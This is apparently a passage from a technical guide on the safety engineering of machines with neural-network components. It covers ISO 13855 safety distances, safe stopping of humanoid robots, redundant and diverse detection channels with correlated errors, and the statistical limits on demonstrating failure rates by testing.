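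At the danger zone, the network outputs only "run" or "stop". To restrict "run" correctly, a supervisor would have to detect whether somebody is in the zone, which is the task the network was given. Switching is therefore the more natural design, but it can contain only the misses that the monitor detects. Limiting could still make the machine less dangerous, for example by capping its speed so that it stops sooner.

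### The stopping-time budget

A backup that starts too late is no better than none. ISO 13855, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), specifies how far a protective device must be from the hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a manufacturer's guide, gives the current formula:

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, normally 1.6 m/s for walking. T is the time from detection until the machine no longer endangers anybody. D_DS is how far a hand or arm can reach before the device reacts, and Z covers other factors, such as measurement errors.

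In the running example, people come into view 90 centimetres from the moving parts, and the machine needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A monitor that needs five frames adds 0.25 seconds, and therefore 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 metres. Together the two times take up

1.6 × (0.3 + 0.25) = 0.88 m

That leaves 2 centimetres. The earlier allowance of six frames was based on a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, and only five frames fit at the standard's speed.

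With the other two terms included, 90 centimetres is far too short. DGUV's *3D-Schutzraum* (2026), guidance from the German accident insurers, applies the formula to cameras and 3D scanners above a robot, also with a response time of 0.3 seconds. The last column adds the five-frame monitor.

| Smallest object the device detects reliably | Allowance for reach | Allowance for detection and position errors | Distance S | With the monitor |
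|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm | 105 mm | 973 mm | 1,373 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm | 120 mm | 1,450 mm | 1,850 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm | 250 mm | 1,580 mm | 1,980 mm |

A camera that detects whole bodies but not arms would have to cover nearly two metres around the hazard. If it could also detect an arm from the elbow upwards, only the forearm and hand could reach in unnoticed. This would shorten that distance by about 60 centimetres, which is more than making the monitor instantaneous would.

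Enlarging the zone causes more unwanted stops and gives people more reason to bypass the device. In a mixed-reality experiment by the insurers' research institute, 20 people working next to a virtual robot entered a box-shaped zone considerably more often than a spherical one, which had less volume and no corners. The experiment also supported the figure of 1.6 m/s for walking speed, but ISO 13855 does not cover running. Somebody running at 3 m/s would cover 75 centimetres during the monitor's five frames.

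For a moving machine, the formula adds the distance the hazard itself travels. If the truck needs 0.3 seconds to react and 1 second to brake, it covers 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 metres. A person walking towards it covers 1.6 × 1.3, or about 2.1 metres, in the same time. The truck would have to detect this person about 3.7 metres away, plus allowances for reach and measurement errors. Its stopping distance of 1 metre, and the h based on it, are enough only for obstacles that stand still.

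### When stopping is itself dangerous

Some machines cannot be switched off safely. ZVEI's *Fehlertoleranz in der Maschinensicherheit* (2019), a white paper from the German electrical industry association, advises against cutting the power where this would create a hazard, for example by releasing a clamped tool. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air but can fly in a safe circle as a backup.

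Walking humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because they fall over without power, so the backup depends on the same kind of control as normal operation. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", since machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is passive and therefore safe. In their August 2026 study, they put a Unitree G1 robot in a 3 × 1.5 metre work cell with a light curtain on its open side, and examined each step from when the light curtain was interrupted to when the robot stood balanced.

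| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain reacts | 11 ms |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller evaluates it | 15–40 ms |
| The radio link transmits the stop command | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before a timeout |
| The robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| The robot reaches a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but the times in the table add up to this only if the radio link takes 39 milliseconds. If the link takes the full 192 milliseconds before the timeout, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, and a walking person covers about 25 centimetres more than in the stated worst case.

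The last step takes most of the time. A more abrupt stop is not necessarily safer, because it can knock the robot off balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still, so designers have to calculate the distance for the worst moment in the stride.

Ding and colleagues also interrupted the radio link in four different ways, three times each. Each time, the robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, recommends this sort of test, in which testers inject a fault and measure how often and how quickly the fallback succeeds. But after only twelve trials, even with no falls, the true fall rate could still be as high as about one stop in five, at 95% confidence.

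The bigger problem is that nobody has a failure rate for the balancing software. In a conventional emergency stop, two monitored contactors cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours in the Siemens circuit used as a reference. On the humanoid, the balancing software replaces these contactors. The failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the rates of its parts, so the rate for the whole function is unknown, however good the light curtain and the safety controller are.

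A learned monitor could predict whether the robot can still stop safely and intervene before it loses that ability. Ding and colleagues think this would help reduce the risk but would not be enough for certification, because the monitor outputs only a probability. Until this problem is solved, they recommend limiting the walking speed and treating a fall as a hazard that needs physical protection. A fence that keeps people out of the robot's falling range would protect them even if the balancing software failed.

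### Degraded operation

In degraded operation, a machine can keep running in a restricted way after a fault instead of stopping completely, much as a car with run-flat tyres can drive slowly to a garage. The main safety benefit is indirect, because people have less reason to tamper with a protective device that doesn't stop production at every fault.

The ZVEI white paper describes three variants for safety functions with two channels, after one channel has failed:

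- The machine continues for a limited time on the remaining channel. In current systems this can be up to a week, after which the machine must stop unless somebody has repaired the fault.
- The machine continues indefinitely while people take extra precautions, such as putting up barriers or assigning specially trained staff.
- The machine continues indefinitely while other safety functions make up for the lost protection, for example by allowing dangerous movements only at creep speed.

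A part called the decider chooses between these variants and a stop. It has to be at least as reliable as the safety function, because it must establish that a random hardware failure is the only cause of the fault. Systematic and common-cause failures are never tolerable under this scheme.

This excludes most errors of a learned component. If a monitor finds that the frozen network overlooks people in white overalls, the cause is systematic, and the network would keep overlooking them if the machine kept running. A broken camera in a two-camera system could qualify if the other camera's channel can perform the safety function alone.

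A slow mode can still be legitimate if its safety does not depend on the network. At 0.3 m/s, the truck travels 9 centimetres during its reaction time and just over 2 centimetres while braking. A pressure-sensitive bumper with 15 centimetres of give could therefore stop it before its rigid parts reach anybody. The designer would have to assess this mode as a separate safety function, including the force of the bumper on a person. Each trip would take almost seven times as long, which is acceptable for clearing an aisle but hardly for a whole shift.

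### Do safe limits leave the AI anything to do?

According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it merely mimics the limiter, and the benefit of using AI disappears. For example, if the designer wants the truck to be able to stop within 25 centimetres anywhere in the warehouse, a fixed limit would have to be 1 m/s everywhere. If the planner always requests a higher speed, the truck travels at 1 m/s all day, a speed that a single line of conventional code could have set.

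A limit that depends on the state answers part of this objection, because it allows 2 m/s wherever the truck has enough room. But barrier conditions can also forbid more than safety requires. With α = 1, the truck must start slowing 3 metres from a shelf, although it could keep its speed for another second and still stop. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) proves that the usual condition is sufficient but not necessary for staying safe, and describes an adjustable factor in front of α that relaxes the condition where there is still room.

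ISO/IEC likewise calls the safe sets from barrier functions "typically conservative", and suggests using these sets to decide when to switch to a conventional controller. The planner then operates unrestricted for longer, but the eventual intervention is more abrupt.

Limits can also interfere with the machine's task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) examines systems that come to rest in the wrong place, drift away without bound or circle endlessly because of the filter. For instance, a truck whose destination lies directly behind a pillar might stop safely in front of the pillar and never reach its destination.

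Auto GCAS is the best evidence that a safety system can leave its user almost complete freedom. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started to pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not disturb an attentive pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so.

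This success is hard to repeat with machines near people. Auto GCAS has a digital map of the ground, which does not move, whereas a person can walk towards the truck. The next table gives the truck's highest safe speed for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, without allowances for reach or measurement errors.

| Distance | Obstacle standing still | Person walking towards the truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.9 m/s | almost 0 |
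| 1 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 2 m | 2 m/s (the truck's maximum) | 1.1 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 1.7 m/s |

In a warehouse where people are seldom within four metres of the truck, the planner can choose routes and speeds almost freely. In a packing area where somebody is always within a metre, the truck would crawl whatever speed the planner chose, and ISO/IEC's objection would be justified. Before building anything, designers can find out which case applies by recording how far people usually are from the truck's path and calculating how often the supervisor would intervene.

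## Redundancy and diversity

A machine can have several channels that monitor the danger zone all the time, instead of switching to a backup after an alarm. A channel is a complete path from a sensor to the decision to stop. Redundancy means that more than one channel does the same job, and diversity means that the channels do it in different ways.

Suppose two cameras hang side by side above the zone, each with its own computer running a copy of the same network. If one computer breaks down, the other can still stop the machine, but both copies of the network fail on the same inputs. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky draw the same distinction between physical failures and design faults for conventional systems in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*.

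In a common-cause failure, several channels fail from one shared cause. The cause can also lie outside the network, for example in a shared power supply or in low sun that blinds both cameras.

Some kinds of redundancy need no second sensor. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions redundancy in time, in which a computer runs a calculation three times and uses the majority result. This catches an error caused by a bit flipping during one run, but not one caused by a wrong weight in memory, because all three runs use that weight.

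### Voting rules

The designer has to decide how many channels must report a person before the machine stops. Suppose each channel misses one person in 1,000 entries and wrongly reports a person in one of 100 harmless scenes, such as a passing pallet. If the channels' errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| The machine stops if a person is reported by | Missed people | False stops |
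|---|---|---|
| a single channel, with no other installed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 harmless scenes |
| either of two channels | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| both of two channels | about 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| any of three channels | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 in 100 |
| at least two of three channels | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

The two-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error, but if one channel breaks and never reports a person, both of the others have to detect the person, and the machine misses twice as many people as with a single channel. Morikawa and Matsubara recommend that each redundant component detect its own faults and then stop its output. The voting logic should treat this missing output as a report of a person.

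An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, often by averaging their scores. The aim is a strong classifier made of several weak ones, which still works if one of them fails. However, averaging can make the ensemble miss a person whom some of its networks detect. If three networks give a crouching worker scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2, the average is 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the machine keeps running even though two of the networks detected the worker. Using the highest score instead avoids this but causes more false stops.

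### The mathematics of shared difficulty

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption of independence. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models programs that fail together, and the model applies equally well to networks.

Let q(s) be the probability that a newly developed network misses the person in situation s. The randomness comes from the development, for example from which pictures the team happens to collect. If two teams work independently, the probability that both networks miss the person in this situation is q(s)². Averaged over all situations, this gives

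P(both miss) = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The last step is the definition of variance. The variance is zero only if all situations are equally difficult, so multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only in that case.

In each row of the next table, a single channel misses one person in 1,000. The rows differ in how the misses are distributed.

| Share of situations that are hard | Misses per channel in hard situations | Both channels miss |
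|---|---|---|
| 100% (all equally hard) | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

In the middle row, the squared average contributes 0.000001 and the variance 0.000099. At one entry per hour, the two channels are therefore still a hundred times above the limit for performance level d, although multiplying their miss rates would give a result right at the limit. It would take four such channels to meet that limit. In the last row, adding the second channel has no benefit.

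Majority voting can make an error more likely. In a situation where 90% of all networks would miss a person, at least two out of three do so with a probability of about 97%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known evidence against independence is an experiment published in 1986 by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experimenters ran it on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than if their failures had been independent. Many of the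 shared failures came from a few difficult geometric calculations that different programmers had got wrong.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of human programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the agents had received.

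Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two thirds of all possible groups of three had no failures. If the programs had failed independently, however, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.5. The experiment therefore supports using several versions, but not multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often the group fails.

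### Do separately trained networks make the same errors?

Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of image network to recognise skin diseases. All five misclassified the same 823 pictures, whereas chance alone would have produced between zero and three shared errors.

Six experienced dermatologists then examined 190 of the difficult pictures and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. They were right in 29.6% of their assessments of the difficult pictures and 66.2% of the others. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in the pictures themselves, as the model of Eckhardt and Lee assumes. Cino and colleagues regard poor image quality as a main cause, but the dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 pictures for it. The networks had also learned from the same data, which probably explains some of the overlap.

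Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, studied a case closer to danger-zone monitoring. They ran several object detectors on 2,000 pictures from a driving simulator and counted how often two detectors were wrong about the same object, including false detections. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the highest share possible if the two detectors' errors were independent, given the pair's combined error rate.

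| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Maximum if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Even the most diverse of these pairs shares nearly twice as many errors as it would if the two models' errors were independent, and the two YOLO models share about four times as many.

Nagao and Machida also compared two ways of adding channels. YOLOv8n alone was wrong on 19.4% of objects. When five different detectors processed the same picture, all five were wrong on 4.4%. When YOLOv8n processed pictures from five cameras spread over 1.2 metres, it was wrong in all five pictures on 9.7%. At least in this simulator, using different models reduced shared errors more than using different viewpoints.

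These shares assume a voting rule that always picks the right answer, which no real rule can do. The best result with a real rule came from combining four detectors and requiring at least two to agree. This combination had an average precision of 0.609, against 0.588 for the best single detector. For a danger zone, a rule that stops the machine when any detector reports a person would miss only the people whom every detector misses, but it would also stop the machine for every detector's false alarms.

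Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar pattern with small image classifiers trained on the same data. Errors correlated strongly between similar types of model and mostly weakly between different types. They warn that models built on the same pre-trained network can inherit its defects, so detectors from two suppliers may be less diverse than they appear. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the errors of language models become more alike as the models become more capable. Whether this also holds for person detectors is an open question. If it does, buying the two best detectors on the market is a poor way to get diversity.

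### Making the channels different

The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists several ways to make channels differ. The table applies some of them to the danger zone.

| What differs | Shared error it can prevent | Shared error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | both networks have learned from summer pictures only | neither collection shows a welder |
| Teams and labelling rules | both sets of labels leave out half-hidden people | both teams work from the same vague specification |
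| Type of model | both networks have the same structural weakness | both have learned from the same faulty labels |
| Formulation of the task | both networks fail to recognise unusual clothing as a person | dirt on the lens hides the person |
| Sensor | darkness blinds both cameras | a pallet hides the person from both sensors |

If the task is formulated differently for each network, one might detect people while the other detects anything that doesn't belong in an empty zone. The second network could then detect the welder without being trained to recognize welders.

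If the designer deliberately makes the channels different, each has its own difficulty function, q_A and q_B, and the formula becomes

P(both miss) = (average of q_A) × (average of q_B) + covariance of q_A and q_B

The covariance is negative if situations that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other. The two channels can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Feldt (1998), in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, credits this result to Littlewood and Miller, who proved it in 1989.

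Suppose a camera misses 10% of people in darkness and a laser scanner misses 10% in dust. Each condition applies to 1% of entries, and neither sensor misses anybody otherwise. If darkness and dust never coincide, the two sensors never miss the same person. If they coincide in 0.1% of entries, both sensors miss the same person in one entry out of 100,000. This rate is ten times lower than for the two similar channels in the earlier example, but ten times higher than if the sensors' misses were independent. The overlap between the hard situations therefore matters more than the miss rate of either sensor.

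Testing can increase the overlap between two networks' errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off between making each software version more reliable and keeping the versions diverse. If developers test both networks on the same pictures and retrain both after every miss, the remaining misses are likely to be in situations that the pictures don't show, which are the same for both networks.

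### How much a second kind of sensor helps

Many recent systems combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. *CLIFE* (2026) tested this combination at a roadside. A higher score means that the system tracked road users better.

| Weather | Camera only | Lidar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 67.7 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| Cloudy | 63.2 | 60.1 | 65.4 |
| Light rain | 59.5 | 70.1 | 65.8 |

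The combination was about two points better than the better sensor alone in sun and cloud, but worse than lidar alone in light rain.

Other experiments also show large gains in some cases and losses in others. In *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to a detector with a camera and radar raised its average precision in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4. But adding a camera to a detector with lidar and radar lowered one of its scores in five of seven weather conditions. With a method that accounts for the sensors' reliability, the score fell in only two. *SAMFusion* (2025) found that conventional camera-lidar detectors did much worse in fog and snow, while a method that adapts to its sensors raised the score for pedestrians in fog by a factor of up to two.

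When a system merges the data from all its sensors into a single result, adding a second sensor can do harm, because a camera image full of raindrops can spoil good lidar data. If each sensor has its own channel and the machine stops when either channel detects a hazard, a camera obscured by rain cannot override a detection by the lidar. Adding a channel in this way can cause more false stops but not more missed hazards. Separate channels are therefore easier to justify for a safety function than merged data, even if merging gives a better average score.

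Different sensors can still fail from a common cause. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at the same time, and that this made safety violations in automated driving significantly more frequent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software that delays or freezes the data, and to calibration faults, where each sensor appears healthy but their positions no longer match. A forklift that knocks the sensors' shared bracket could shift both views, leaving part of the danger zone covered by neither sensor.

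### An orchard robot with many channels

Bell (2019), in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, proposed a safety system for a large robot that drives through kiwifruit orchards. The risk assessment called for level d or e, depending on how much the robot would meet untrained people. Bell's answer was to combine several channels based on lidar and cameras:

| Channel | How it works | Test result |
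|---|---|---|
| Lidar, vests | looks for strong reflections from high-visibility vests | no misses among people in vests within 4 metres |
| Lidar, objects | counts measured points in the space ahead | no miss rate given |
| Lidar, people | groups points into objects, which a small network classifies | 95.4% of objects classified correctly |
| Two cameras, objects | measures distances and counts points in the space ahead | no miss rate given |
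| Two cameras, people | a network outlines people, and the second camera provides their distance | the network missed 18 of 285 people |
| One camera, path | checks whether a person's outline overlaps the robot's path | missed 14 of 215 people in the path |

The simplest lidar channels run on microcontrollers and the camera channels on larger computers. Bell also suggested different software frameworks for the networks. All channels report to a safety controller rated for level e, which controls the emergency stop and compares the channels. For example, if one channel detects a person within 4 metres but the vest detector reports nothing, somebody may be there without a vest, and the robot can stop.

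The design contains diversity, but less than the number of channels suggests. The last two channels in the table use outlines from the same network. If one camera breaks, the path check can still work with the other, but if the network overlooks a person, both channels miss that person. Similarly, all three lidar channels depend on the same lidar. The object channels add the most diversity because they don't have to recognise a person. In an orchard, however, they probably also stop the machine for low branches.

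Bell rejected another lidar network because its algorithm was too similar to that of the camera network. It had missed 77 of 719 people. Even if its errors had been independent of the camera network's, both would have missed about one person in 150 in a single frame:

18/285 × 77/719 ≈ 0.007

The networks would detect some of these people in later frames, but the result is still far short of level d. The controller's rating doesn't make up the difference, because it doesn't cover the networks that supply its inputs.

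Bell also describes a camera network that classified 99.4% of its test pictures correctly but, in the orchard, recognised people standing outside the robot's path in only 2 of 300 pictures. Bell advised against using the network and suspected that the training pictures might not match the field conditions. If so, other networks trained on similar pictures could fail in the same conditions, even if their structures differed.

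### Can anyone show that channels are independent?

The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows developers to argue that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, and recommends supporting this argument with simulation. But a simulation can reveal shared misses only in the situations it covers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments. Their failure-rate targets are stricter than those of level d, but the problem is similar. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, however, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more.

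As with a monitor, developers can avoid the assumption by measuring the share of the first channel's misses that the second catches. Level d would require a share of more than 99.9%, but in the example with 1% hard situations it is only 90%. To demonstrate 99.9%, developers would need about 3,000 misses by the first channel, which would take about three million entries. A second channel therefore saves little testing if they have to prove the joint miss rate by counting.

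Looking directly for situations in which both channels fail takes much less effort. Testers can recreate the situations in which one channel is weak, such as a crouching worker in white overalls, and check whether the other channel detects the person. If both miss the person, the designer knows where a different sensor or another viewpoint is needed. Even if the testers find no shared misses, the channels may still share a weakness in a situation that nobody tried.

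## What failure rate can be shown

An assessor wants to know how often the whole safety function fails dangerously, including any monitors and extra channels around the detector. For performance level d, this must be less than once in a million hours. Tests on images instead measure figures such as the share of people the detector misses, and converting these into an hourly failure rate requires several assumptions.

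### From pictures to hours

Suppose the detector misses the person in 1% of its test pictures, all of which come from the first seven frames of an entry. The machine can tolerate six missed frames, so a person is in danger only if the detector misses all seven. How often this happens depends on how the misses are distributed:

| Distribution of the misses | Entries with seven missed frames |
|---|---|
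| independent in every frame | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 0.1% of people in every frame, the other misses scattered | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% of people in every frame, nobody else | 1 in 100 |

At one entry per hour, the same test result is compatible with failure rates that differ by a factor of a trillion, so testers have to use complete entries instead of single pictures.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, count the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as one input, and therefore as one trial, if the software returns to the same initial state after each use. By this rule, all the frames from one entry into the danger zone form one trial, provided that nothing, such as the memory of a tracking program, carries over to the next entry. If each entry lasts 72 frames, a manufacturer who reports three million frames without a miss has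 tested only about 42,000 entries.

The formula for converting trials to hours comes from Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of a failure within t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ K × p × t

With one entry per hour, K is 1, so the detector must miss fewer than one entry in a million. With ten entries per hour, the limit would be one in ten million. If the developers instead used frames as inputs, K would be 72,000 and the limit would be about one in 70 billion frames. That limit would make sense only if every missed frame were dangerous.

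### Three million entries without a miss

If the detector misses a share p of all entries, the probability that it misses none of n independent entries is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A test with no misses in three million entries therefore supports the claim "fewer than one in a million" with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the table by Ladkin and Littlewood implies 4.6 million entries. If the test has one miss, 95% confidence requires about 4.7 million entries.

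Even a detector that meets the requirement will often fail this test. With a true miss rate of one in two million, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through three million entries without a miss. For a 90% chance, its miss rate would have to be about one in 28 million.

At one entry per hour, one machine would take 342 years to collect three million entries. Running recordings of entries through the network is much faster. The seven frames of a recording take 0.35 seconds at normal speed, so one computer could process all the recordings in 12 days. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with infrequent inputs needs far less test time if each test is short, but point out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct. Checking all the recordings would take about 16 person-years at 38 seconds each, the time for the simplest label check described earlier.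 Finding three million entries that are independent and typical of the machine's use is still the hardest part.

### The case against testing alone

Ladkin and Littlewood name two works from 1993 as the standard references on this problem, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini. The core of the argument runs as follows:

1. Some systems may fail only so rarely that testers would have to wait extremely long to observe a failure.
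2. Testers who look only at inputs and outputs need several times as many trials as there are, on average, between two failures at the permitted rate.
3. A mathematical model can replace some of these trials only by adding an assumption, and checking that assumption takes about as many trials as it saves.
4. Nobody can carry out that many trials.
5. Therefore testing alone cannot show that such a system is safe enough.

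Butler and Finelli considered aircraft systems with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a system would fail on average once in more than a million years of operation. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

For the third premise, they examine models that extrapolate from past corrections. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years. Another assumption of this kind is that redundant programs fail independently.

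The fourth premise is weaker for machines than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli classify failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as "moderate reliability", a range that includes the limit for level d. On the experiment's trend line, the program would reach one failure per million inputs after nine corrections, and finding the ninth bug would take about 270,000 inputs. But this result doesn't apply to a neural network, because retraining can introduce new misses.

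Level e is considerably harder to show. With four entries per hour, its limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour allows one miss in 40 million entries, so a test would need 120 million entries. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case, which fits both cases here.

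### Adding what the assessor already believes

Bayesian inference combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believed before the test. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about it. The method then uses the distribution consistent with those statements that gives the least favourable result.

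Suppose an assessor is confident to a degree θ that the miss rate is no higher than a goal ε, which is much lower than the required limit p. In the worst case, the detector either only just reaches the goal or is only just above the limit. After n entries without a miss, the confidence that it meets the limit is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the danger zone, with a limit of one in a million and a goal of one in 100 million, this gives:

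| Prior confidence that the detector reaches the goal | Entries without a miss for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

The method reduces the testing needed only if the assessor is more than about 50% confident before testing. The last row shows how much this prior confidence contributes, since an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test.

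Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. According to a classical calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough, but with 10% prior confidence, 476 million are needed. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the assessor's goal, because the prior statements leave open the possibility that the car only just reaches that goal.

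Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify conventionally. This makes the method more suitable for a machine in which a conventional supervisor limits the network's effect than for one in which the network works alone. For the network, a prior confidence of 90% would have to come largely from the development measures, and there is little evidence of how much those reduce dangerous errors.

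The results are also very sensitive to failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that makes one error after a long error-free record. If the log shows whether the error was a miss or a false alarm, sometimes no number of further correct decisions can restore the assessor's confidence. This is because the assessor may not have ruled out that every sufficiently good monitor makes only one kind of error, and in the worst case the observed error is of the other kind. If the log doesn't show the kind of error, a finite number of further correct decisions is enough. A calculation from this less detailed log can therefore be far too optimistic, even if it looks cautious.

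### Doubts about independence

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. But the same 20 workers might account for all three million entries into the danger zone, in the same clothes and the same light. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists other reasons why failures cluster. For example, conditions can drift into a range where the software fails and stay there for a while.

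Salako and Zhao include the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation. They find that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, more testing without failures will eventually reduce confidence in the system. This is because a very long run without a miss may mean either that the detector is excellent or that conditions have stayed favourable throughout, and in a worst-case calculation the second explanation can gain weight as the run gets longer. In an example by Salako and Muhammad with a much looser limit of one error in 100 decisions, confidence rises and then falls towards zero unless the assessor is completely certain of independence.

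A manufacturer can reduce this problem by spreading the test over many factories, seasons and work crews. A thousand entries at each of 3,000 sites are better evidence than three million at one site, even though the simple formula gives them equal weight.

### Bounds calculated from the training data

A generalization bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose using such bounds in the calculation of hazard rates. A typical bound has the form

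true error rate ≤ error rate on the training data + f

where f depends on the type of model, the training data and the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The more different models the training could have produced, the larger f becomes, because one of many models may fit the training data by luck.

The simplest bounds are useless for large networks. A network with ten million 32-bit weights has 2^320,000,000 possible versions. With a million training pictures, a standard textbook bound gives an f of about 10.5, or 1,050%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Bringing a comparable bound down to one in a million would take more than 200 trillion training pictures, even if the network made no errors on them.

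Newer bounds are much tighter, but Kaindl and Kramer concede that those available in 2020 were still orders of magnitude above the measured error. They consider these bounds useful for choosing between models. A separate test set avoids the problem because the developers finalize the network before using the set, so the 3/n rule applies whatever the network's size.

These bounds also assume that the training and operating data come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer suggest adding unusual cases to the training data whenever the bound is too high, but acknowledge that this may invalidate the assumption.

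### Testing where misses are likely

Testers can save effort by over-representing rare dangerous situations, as developers do in the training data. Suppose 1% of entries are hard, because the person is crouching or half hidden. If the detector misses nobody in 30,000 hard entries, its miss rate among them is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Hard entries then contribute

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

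or one miss per million entries, after a hundredth of the testing.

The calculation leaves out the other 99% of entries. To show by testing that these contribute practically nothing, the testers would again need millions of trials. They can avoid those trials only by assuming they know which situations are hard. They also have to know how common those situations are. If 3% of entries are hard instead of 1%, the bound is three times as high.

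This kind of testing is much better at finding weaknesses than at proving a failure rate. A test with 30,000 crouching people could reveal a weakness that would appear only a few times in a million ordinary entries.

### Simulation

A simulator can produce millions of images with their correct answers, including scenes that would be too dangerous to stage with real people. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

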